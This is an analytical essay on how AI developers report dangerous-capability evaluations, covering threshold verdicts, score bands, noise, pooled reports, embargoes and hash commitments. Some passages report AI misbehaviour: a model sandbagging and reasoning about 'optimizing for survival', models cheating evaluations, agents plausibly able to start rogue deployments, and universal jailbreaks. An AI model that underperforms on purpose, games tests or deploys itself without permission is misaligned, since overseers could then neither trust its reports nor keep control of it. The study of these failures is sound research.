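OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, for 102 attempts. The gain of three percentage points amounts to about three more successes, which could easily be chance. Cyber Range provides better evidence of an advance, although a model passes a scenario there if it succeeds once in 16 attempts. Irregular used different software to run the two models, so its comparison is only approximate. It also found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in another of its tests, CyScenarioBench, which involves planning and carrying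 out multi-stage attacks. The results support OpenAI's cautious wording better than Altman's.

Publishing the results also lets readers find mistakes. In its commentary, OpenAI says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved a Cyber Range scenario called Leaked Token, but the results table shows that GPT-5.2-Codex solved it and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed. The totals agree with the table, so the error is probably in the commentary. It doesn't affect the verdict, but readers couldn't have found it if OpenAI had published only a one-line statement.

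### From "cannot rule out" to "reached"

OpenAI's verdicts on GPT-6 Astra changed within a month. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many hardened real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that one of its models had reached this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. Rivals learned that the unreleased model had advanced significantly in coding and cybersecurity. The public learned that OpenAI was worried, but not whether the model had the capability.

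The announcement had consequences even though the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. These measures make the warning more credible, because a company might exaggerate a model's power to impress investors but has less reason to delay its own research to do so.

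On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) changed the verdict to "meets". Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

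This is strong evidence but not conclusive on its own, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI may have had further evidence, or its experts may have judged that the ability would carry over to other systems. If they were wrong, OpenAI was more cautious than it needed to be. Two days later, the company released Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

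Outsiders can more easily check a claim that a model has reached a threshold than a claim that it has not, because a developer can demonstrate a capability by using it. When OpenAI reports a zero-day to the software's maintainers, they can confirm that the flaw is real. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that a later OpenAI model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them as high severity and began releasing fixes. A developer has no comparable way to demonstrate that a model cannot do something, since a failed test may only reflect weak elicitation.

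According to the same report, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and exploiting flaws, as Critical in November 2026. Because Astra already had that rating and OpenAI has no higher one, readers can no longer tell from its cybersecurity ratings how much more dangerous each new model is.

### Below the threshold but still dangerous

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

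The verdict and the warning can both be true. A well-funded weapons programme already employs experts, and a model could make them much faster without being able to replace any of them. CB-2 is about replacement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 thresholds, raises a similar problem in cybersecurity, where AI could greatly help human attackers before it automates their work. A threshold that depends on replacing or automating people may therefore miss the earlier danger from AI that assists them.

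If Anthropic had published only its verdict, the public would have learned that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the same verdict Anthropic later gave for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The public would not have known that the decision was difficult, or that much of the protection now came from safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability. That reliance on safeguards is the most important fact for a government deciding how urgently to check them, or to check how well Anthropic guards its model against theft.

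The short additional sentence restored much of the information that the verdict had left out. From it, a hostile state could also learn that an unprotected copy of the model would be worth stealing. But the sentence contained no score, method or pathogen, so it gave attackers little practical help and rivals little idea of how Anthropic had built the model.

Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5.5 is harder to assess because it relies on an earlier verdict. The company said that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 from meeting CB-2. This comparison is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but several modest improvements can add up to a large one, so it is reassuring only if Anthropic also checks each model directly against the threshold.

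### When the threshold moves

Developers write their own thresholds and can revise them. One example is the CB-2 threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework. CB-2 used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' third-party tracker of company policies. In version 3.3, the test is instead whether a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, a change Anthropic called a clarification.

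The tracker links the change to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a predecessor of Mythos 5. If the tracker's account is right, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 by the newer wording. The older wording would have made it harder to place a model below the threshold if it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such a model might still have fallen below it, for instance if it helped mainly with known weapons, but outsiders need to see both definitions to debate this.

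A developer can also keep a rating's name while changing the rules for releasing a model with that rating. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, which ruled out High and Critical models. OpenAI's revised policy of April 2025 allowed the release of High models with adequate safeguards, and said the company would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. By 2026, OpenAI had released Astra at Critical on the ground that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

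Developers can have good reasons to revise a threshold. OpenAI wrote the first version of its framework in 2023, well before its models approached these levels. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then concluded that it needed a broader approach that also covered risks during training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

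Anthropic has also made its policy more flexible. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identified flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and developing novel weapons.

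An overall assessment can cover dangers that a fixed threshold misses, such as the help Mythos 5 might give to experts. But it is harder to hold a company accountable under one, because no particular result requires the company to act. When a definition changes, the developer could partly address this by judging the next model under both the old and the new wording. Readers could then tell whether a different result came from the model or from the new definition, and rivals would learn at most one extra yes-or-no answer.

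### Whether the tests support the verdict

The best-known criticism of these verdicts came in 2025 from Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices. His AI Lab Watch piece, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually fail to explain why their results indicate safety, even when the models do well. It also says the companies put too little effort into elicitation and publish too little for outsiders to tell how much the weak elicitation matters.

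Stein-Perlman's analysis of OpenAI's o3 shows how a threshold conclusion can be hard to check even when test results are published. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but had not crossed that threshold. It published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. A reader might reasonably have taken these results as evidence that the threshold had been crossed. OpenAI didn't explain how they led to its conclusion, or what results would have changed it.

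The GPT-5.3-Codex card addresses some of this criticism in cybersecurity by explaining why OpenAI chose its tests, what they leave out and why passing them is not conclusive. However, the text does not state the values of the canary thresholds, so readers cannot tell how far GPT-5.2-Codex fell short or whether another company would have drawn the line elsewhere. For example, the 58% that Larkfield's model scored would trigger precautions if the company's canary threshold were 50%, but not if it were 60%.

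A more recent concern is that a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.3-Codex and found that it sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, has argued that developers' assessments of their models' alignment are less reliable than the developers suggest, partly because models may recognise tests and hold back. A "not reached" verdict is therefore incomplete without an account of how the developer checked for sandbagging.

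The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues would make such verdicts easier to challenge. A developer that followed it would say what result would have overturned its conclusion, and could do so without revealing a hazardous method. Stein-Perlman found that this information was missing for o3. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with the standard and calls for more openness where reporting is limited. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds similar gaps in evaluation reports more generally. Most omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

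A developer that has to leave something out can at least describe the omission. OpenAI said its published account of GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity safeguards was a summary of a longer internal report, which contained details that might help attackers. It also said its Safety Advisory Group had relied on the full report. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, why, and who used it, although the group is part of OpenAI and was reviewing the company's own decision.

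Similarly, Larkfield could keep its 58% score private but publish its threshold and describe its elicitation, so that outsiders could question both. Adding that the decision had been close, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, would be enough to warn them that the margin was thin.

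## Score bands, verbal ratings and figures pooled across companies

A developer can disclose more than a verdict without revealing its model's exact score. Larkfield, whose model scored 58%, could publish a band such as "50 to 60%", round the score to "about 60%", or add a random amount to it before publishing. It could also let an outside body pool the score with other companies' results, or publish the score without naming the model.

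Score bands, verbal ratings and pooled figures all hide a company's score from someone who reads a single release. Rivals, however, can compare several releases and check them against what they already know.

### Bands and rounding

A band reveals most about a score when the next model falls in a different band. Suppose Larkfield reports this model as "50 to 60%" and the next one as "60 to 70%". If public benchmarks suggest that the new model is only about three points better, readers can infer that the old one scored between 57% and 60% and the new one between 60% and 63%. A second set of bands with different edges also narrows the range. If a government puts Larkfield's first model at "55 to 65%", anyone who has seen both statements knows that its score is between 55% and 60%.

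Rounding also creates bands, centred on the rounded figure, so "about 60%" means roughly 55 to 65%. Rounding Larkfield's score this way would mislead readers into thinking the model had reached the company's 60% threshold. Finer rounding hides very little. On a 200-question test, each answer is worth half a percentage point, so a score rounded to "58%" could come from only two or three possible results.

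Ranking companies as well as placing them in bands reveals their order within each band. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks companies and grades their safety practices, rather than their models' capabilities, from A+ to F. Changes in rank are hard to interpret. Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but xAI's fall alone would have lifted Meta by one place.

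### Random noise

Suppose Larkfield adds random noise with a standard deviation of ten points to a score. Readers can then learn little about the exact score from a single published figure. But if the company publishes the same result repeatedly with fresh noise each time, the errors cancel out in the average, which is typically within about two points of the true score after 25 releases and about one point after 100. Larkfield can prevent this by drawing the noise once and reusing it for every statement about that result.

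Differential privacy, which the computer scientists Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, makes the protection precise. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the less the output can depend on any one record. Each release weakens the protection because the ε values add up, so ten releases with an ε of 0.1 each guarantee only an ε of 1 in total.

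Differential privacy adds noise to hide each record's contribution, so an average stays useful only if it covers many records, and there are few frontier AI companies. If an evaluator published the average score of four companies and treated each company as one record, changing one company's score from 0 to 100% would move the average by 25 points. With an ε of 1, the standard method would then add noise with a standard deviation of about 35 points, which would make the average useless. With 1,000 companies, the standard deviation would be about 0.14 points.

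Noise also makes false claims harder to catch. If Larkfield published 45% and someone later discovered the real score, the company could blame the random draw, and outsiders couldn't check that excuse unless the company could prove how it had made the draw. Noise can also put a published score on the wrong side of a threshold. With a standard deviation of ten points, a real score of 58% would appear above the 60% threshold about 42% of the time.

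### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions have a related problem. Contestants submit predictions, and the host scores them against hidden answers and posts the results on a public leaderboard. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so contestants who submit often enough can raise their scores without improving their methods.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how easily a contestant can inflate a leaderboard score when the answers are all yes or no. The contestant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score better than half, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, so the combined set scores much better on the leaderboard, but it is still no better than guessing on fresh questions. With k submissions and n hidden answers, the false advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n).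 Kaggle, which runs such competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places, which did nothing to stop the attack. With 4,000 hidden answers, the attack works even if the host rounds to the nearest 1.6 percentage points.

Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the last reported one by more than a set step. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. It also rounds each new figure to a multiple of the step. With a step of ten points, an evaluator would report a series of Larkfield models like this:

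| Model | Actual score | Reported score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44% | 40% | First result, rounded |
| Second | 58% | 60% | More than 10 points above 40% |
| Third | 66% | 60% | Less than 10 points above 60% |
| Fourth | 71% | 70% | More than 10 points above 60% |

The reported figure can change only about ten times, no matter how many models Larkfield submits, and this limits what the company can learn about the questions. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. In another version, the host replaces the fixed step with a statistical test and publishes an improvement only if it exceeds one standard error. When Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings barely changed.

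The guarantee weakens if one contestant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator would therefore have to count all of a developer's submissions together, including any from subsidiaries.

The Ladder protects the test questions from the developer. As a side effect, it limits what the public learns about the model, which is sometimes harmful. If regulators required stronger safeguards at 65%, Larkfield's third model would cross that threshold without a change in its reported score. An evaluator using the Ladder for risk findings would need to announce threshold crossings separately, even though each announcement would reveal more about the exact score.

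### Unnamed models

In May 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, published test results for five models, identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were already in public use, and several of the tests were public too, including 95 hacking puzzles written for students. A rival could have run the same puzzles on the leading models and compared the scores with AISI's charts. The match would have been approximate, because AISI used its own software to run the models. Each developer could also identify its own model's colour, because AISI had sent it detailed results for that model, which left only four to work out.

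The Green model complied with up to 28% of AISI's private set of harmful questions, even when no one tried to get around its safeguards. Because the five models were anonymous, businesses that used one of them could not tell whether it was Green.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the institute's only report of its kind so far. Before then, the institute had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report combines results from more than 30 systems, and AISI says it is not meant to compare specific models or developers. Its charts show the best result so far, so the line rises only when a model beats the record, much as in the Ladder.

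The charts preserve the trend, which governments need for planning. For example, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Success on a set of tasks related to self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, rose from under 5% to over 60% in about two years. But only a handful of companies release models at the frontier, so a rival that knows the release dates can often make a good guess about which model caused a jump in a best-so-far line.

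Pooling gives no protection when every member of the group has the same result. AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Anyone who knows that AISI tested a particular model therefore knows that the model had this weakness.

AISI also compared the safeguards of two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. AISI withheld the names, which kept attackers from learning directly which model was easier to misuse. But a skilled attacker could find out by spending ten minutes on each likely candidate, a test most customers could not run.

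AISI names the models in some of its reports. Its publications list includes results from late 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and from 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. If one of these reports uses the same test as a pooled chart, readers may be able to match a named model's score to a point on the chart.

### Four companies in one report

In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants but gives one conclusion for all four. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company before writing the public one.

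The public report covers whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR attributes some material to individual companies. It names Anthropic as the company involved in a separate exercise, in which METR tested defences from the inside, and presents the findings beside the information Anthropic supplied. But in its overall conclusion, METR does not say whether all four companies had agents capable of a rogue deployment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between them. A government can learn from the report that the industry needs better monitoring, but not which company to inspect first.

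Participants can learn more from pooled results than outside readers can. If METR had published an average test score of 50% for the four companies, a company that knew its own score was 35% could calculate that the other three averaged 55%. Three companies that shared their scores with each other could work out the fourth company's score exactly. METR's verbal conclusion doesn't allow this arithmetic, but a company told in its private report that its agents could not start a rogue deployment would still know that the finding came from at least one of the other three.

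Participants could redact material and withdraw without public notice. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then left, perhaps because its results were worse. A pooled finding can therefore describe only the companies willing to be included.

### "Very low" and "low"

Verbal ratings leave both the number and the scale vague. Misaligned models act on aims that their developer did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used "very low" again in its Risk Report of February 2026. In August it raised the rating for misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

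Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had chosen the higher rating because it had become less certain. Its models had behaved unexpectedly during cybersecurity tests, and those incidents were new evidence about how far to trust the arguments, even if they didn't undermine any individual step. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the change as a response to uncertainty, not new evidence, but the incidents make that distinction less clear. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the uncertainty justified "low" even for a reader who accepted most of Anthropic's claims.

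In the same report, Anthropic also retrospectively raised its February rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low", because it had discovered that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. About 50,000 people had generated some 133 million exchanges over 11 months without those filters, though Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse. Someone who saw only the ratings would have seen two identical changes, even though the company made the first because it had lost some confidence in its reasoning and the second because it had found a gap in its safeguards.

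METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on the automation of research, with access to some non-public material, and found that it did not adequately support the rating of "very low".

Verbal risk ratings keep capabilities fairly private. A rating of "low" can describe a weak model or a powerful one with good safeguards, so rivals can infer little about the model's abilities. Words that describe capability directly reveal more, though they are still ambiguous. In August, Anthropic called an unreleased system, Model 2, "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher on the company's general capability index, a gap Zvi equated to roughly a month of progress. On a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, he noted, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. "Somewhat" could describe either gap, but a government worried about automated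 AI research would care much more about the second.

### When precision would mislead

An exact figure can mislead if the measurement is poor. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Publishing either figure alone would have suggested that METR knew the model's time horizon far more precisely than it did.

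Cheating is common enough to make this a general problem. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Elicitation adds uncertainty too. AISI had earlier raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by improving the model's instructions and tools.

A developer that publishes a score range needs to say whether the range reflects real uncertainty or hides a known score. Readers can't tell from the range alone, and only the second kind withholds information from them. METR's range was useful because it came with an explanation of its width.

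Reporting Larkfield's score of 58% as a band of "50 to 60%" could hide a difference that matters to a regulator, even though chance alone puts the model's underlying ability anywhere from about 51% to 65%. The band would also cover a score of 51%, which is about two and a half standard errors below the threshold, while 58% is only about half a standard error below it. A band loses little useful information when every result in it would lead to the same decision, but here a regulator might reasonably demand more testing at 58% and none at 51%.

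### Why certifiers choose coarse grades

Economists have asked why organisations that measure quality precisely often report it vaguely. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier that chooses its fee and how much it reveals. Suppose products are worth anything from £0 to £100, with every value equally likely, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless. If the certifier gives every product the same certificate, a certified product sells for £50, the average value. The certifier can charge almost £50, and every seller will pay because an uncertified product would sell for nothing. Buyers then learn nothing from the certificate, although the certifier could have measured every product exactly. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

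AI evaluators may have a similar incentive even when they do not seek a profit. METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. The need for access can influence what an evaluator discloses, much as the desire for fees influences Lizzeri's certifier. Competition among evaluators might not help, because developers who choose their own evaluators have reason to pick a lenient one if the public cannot tell it from a strict one.

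In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) offer a more favourable explanation for coarse grading. Their certifier wants to inform the public as fully as possible, but participation is voluntary and costly. Exact grades discourage middling candidates, who would pay to receive an unimpressive score. A coarse grade groups them with slightly better candidates, which gives them a reason to take part.

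Giving some candidates the same grade can leave the public better informed, because more candidates take part. Suppose quality is evenly spread from 0 to 100 and taking part costs the equivalent of 10 points. With exact grades, everyone below 20 stays out. A candidate at 19 would keep only 9 after the cost, but the public assumes that those who stay out average 10, so the candidate does better by staying out. Now suppose the certifier gives a single grade to everyone between 12 and 24 and exact grades above that. The public assumes that candidates in this band average 18, so they keep 8 after the cost. Those who stay out now average only 6, so everyone above 12 takes part. The average squared error in the public's estimates of quality falls from about 6.7 to 2.9.

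This argument suits voluntary AI testing well, since a developer that expects unflattering comparisons may refuse to cooperate. It supports METR's decision to avoid rankings if the alternative was a report on fewer companies. But it assumes the public can see who stayed out, which they can't when companies withdraw silently. It also assumes every developer wants a high grade, which may not be true of one facing both investors and regulators. The argument does not support coarse reporting where the law already requires companies to take part.

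Bank stress tests, in which regulators estimate how banks would cope with a crisis, are closer to that situation. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) examines how much a regulator should publish when banks need to sell assets to protect themselves against losses. In a simplified version, each bank needs to sell its assets for at least 100. If five banks have assets worth 110 and five have assets worth 95, the average is 102.5. Buyers who know only this average will pay enough to protect all ten banks, but full disclosure would leave the weaker five exposed.

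If the weaker five each have assets worth only 80, the overall average falls to 95, and disclosing nothing protects none of the banks. The regulator can instead pass the five strong banks and two of the weak ones, and fail the other three. The seven that pass have average assets of just over 101, so all seven are protected, compared with five under full disclosure.

The case for hiding weak banks does not extend to dangerous AI models. A weak bank becomes safer when buyers treat it as average, because it gets the money it needs. A model that can help make a weapon is just as dangerous when the public thinks it is average, and people may take fewer precautions. AI disclosure can also do some harm by encouraging rivals to race, which gives a regulator a reason to conceal how far ahead a model is, but not to pass a model that should fail. Goldstein and Leitner's other result, that silence is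 harmless when the group is sound but becomes harmful as its weakest members get worse, applies better to AI. A pooled AI report can be adequate while every model is far from a threshold, but once one crosses it, a government has to know which company to act on.

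## Delayed publication and sealed commitments

Verdicts, bands and pooled figures are meant to hide an exact result permanently. A developer can instead publish the full finding later, when rivals and attackers can do less with it. Until then, it can publish a commitment, a short string that fixes the contents of the finding without revealing them.

### Embargoes, triggers and lateness

Security researchers have long delayed publishing vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers could exploit, and usually tell the software's maker before the public. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, gave the maker 90 days and then published the details, even if no fix existed. It could allow 14 more days if a fix was nearly ready, and it cut the deadline to seven days if attackers were already using the flaw. The team introduced deadlines because makers were slow to release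 fixes. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that makers had fixed 95.5% of the flaws it reported in time, though they might have fixed many of them without a deadline.

A developer can also wait for an event before publishing, such as a patch, a new safeguard or a rival's launch. When Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it promised to reveal the specifics of many vulnerabilities "after a fix is in place". A patch is a sensible trigger because a flaw is of little use to attackers once users have installed the fix. A rival's launch makes sense if the worry is racing, since news of Larkfield's lead can't spur a competitor that has already caught up. However, a larger lead would then mean a longer wait for the public. If the trigger is a safeguard, Larkfield could delay publication indefinitely by delaying the safeguard. Any arrangement that depends on an event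 therefore also needs a deadline for publication.

Some reports are simply late, with no date or event set for their release, as Google's safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro were in 2025. Google had told the White House that it would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", but according to Transformer, some people argued that the promise set no deadline. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Outsiders cannot tell in the first weeks after a release whether a missing report is late or will never be published.

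Announcing the embargo solves that problem. Willis (2025) described a Project Zero trial in which the team would publish the maker, the product, the report date and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withhold the technical details. Larkfield could similarly announce that it finished a bioweapons evaluation on 1 March and will publish the results on 30 May. A bad result would be harder to hide once the public knew about the test. Larkfield would have to apply the same delay to every result, because if it published good results at once, any delay would signal a bad one.

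Embargoes are weaker for AI developers than for bug hunters because Project Zero sets a deadline that another company has to meet, while a developer that embargoes its own test results sets its own. The developer is also the one embarrassed by publication, so it has a reason to extend the deadline, and nobody can stop it.

### How fast a finding goes stale

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, which is about 3.5 points over a 90-day delay (14 × 90/365). A score that Larkfield publishes after 90 days may still help a rival that is far behind, but it is a poor guide to what Larkfield can do now.

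Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. Once a comparable model is available, outsiders can test it themselves, so Larkfield gains little by hiding its own score. A long delay also makes a warning less useful. If Larkfield held back a biological finding for a year, attackers might have had a similar model for eight months before health officials read about the danger. However, the four-month lag describes general ability, and a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or slower.

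Delaying publication works better for some information than for others. News that might spur a race is less likely to do so as rivals catch up, and a software vulnerability is much less useful to attackers once users install the patch. But instructions for how to make a pathogen remain dangerous over time, so a developer that must withhold them today will probably have to withhold them next year too.

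Vulnerabilities now stay secret for less time because different AI models find the same ones. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as saying that a 90-day window made sense when researchers could expect a flaw to stay private for months, and that it no longer believes this. Anthropic and Project Zero are both shortening their deadlines, as Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* set out:

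| Policy | High and critical flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reported before 2027 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Anthropic, reported from 1 January 2027 | 30 days | 45 days |
| Project Zero, as of November 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | 60 days |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | 30 days |

Project Zero sets one deadline for all flaws because it thinks a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in the ITPro report that the pressure could lead software maintainers to burn out and give up. If he is right, shorter deadlines will lead to more details appearing before there is a patch.

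### How a commitment works

During an embargo, a developer could quietly rewrite its finding. A commitment prevents this by means of a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Larkfield could seal its 58% score as follows:

1. It writes its report and adds a long random string to the file.
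2. It runs the whole file through a hash function.
3. It publishes the hash and the date on which it will open the commitment, and keeps the file secret.
4. On that date, it publishes the file, including the random string.
5. Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the published hash. If they match, Larkfield has not changed the report.

Cryptographers want a commitment to be hiding and binding. It is hiding if nobody can learn the contents from the published string, and binding if the publisher cannot later produce different contents that match that string.

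Binding requires that nobody can find two files with the same hash, a property called collision resistance. A dishonest developer could prepare both files before publishing anything, so it would not need to match an existing hash. With a good 224-bit hash function, finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any computer could make.

Hiding is easier to get wrong. Suppose Larkfield hashes only the number 58. A rival can hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and look for a match, which takes 101 calculations and a tiny fraction of a second on a laptop. Even a hash function that works correctly cannot protect a secret with so few possible values, and a pass/fail verdict has only two. Even the hash of a long report is easy to break if the report follows a public template and the rival can fill in everything except the score.

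The random string prevents this attack. With 128 random bits, there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible files for each score. A machine that tried a billion billion files per second would need more than ten trillion years to try all the files for a single score. Larkfield also needs a new string for each commitment, because opening one reveals its string. It can seal parts of a report separately, for example to open the score after 90 days but keep its elicitation methods sealed for a year.

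The public learns nothing from a sealed score until Larkfield opens it, so the company should publish a verdict alongside it. Adding a hash to a verdict such as "below the threshold" gives rivals no extra information. When Larkfield opens the commitment, readers can check the verdict against the score and see how close it was to the threshold. They still have to trust Larkfield that the model scored 58%, because the hash only proves that the company wrote that number down.

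### The Mythos Preview vulnerabilities

Anthropic used commitments when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that over 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched, and withheld their details.

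Anthropic was much more open about the model's abilities. In a test using Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic was protecting users of unpatched software, which didn't require concealing how capable the model was.

The post includes 15 hashes of undisclosed documents, including ones on attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries. Another describes a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart. Carlini and colleagues explained that a malicious customer could use the flaw to write to the host computer's memory, but did not name the product. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected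 party.

That is 135 days, slightly longer than the four months by which open-weight models trail. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on the day of the post, the deadline would be 20 August. But the 135 days start only when Anthropic reports the flaw, so a flaw still waiting for a human check has no deadline.

The hashes also support much less than the post claims. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had identified thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, but opening all 15 commitments could not confirm that many. They estimated severity from 198 reports that outside experts had reviewed by hand, and the experts agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. They concede in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the files "could be empty".

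The security expert Bruce Schneier raised a similar objection after Anthropic published a progress report. His post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) called it a big problem that the company withheld details and just said "trust us". He also rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Sealed commitments could not settle that dispute at the time, because they provide evidence only once someone opens them.

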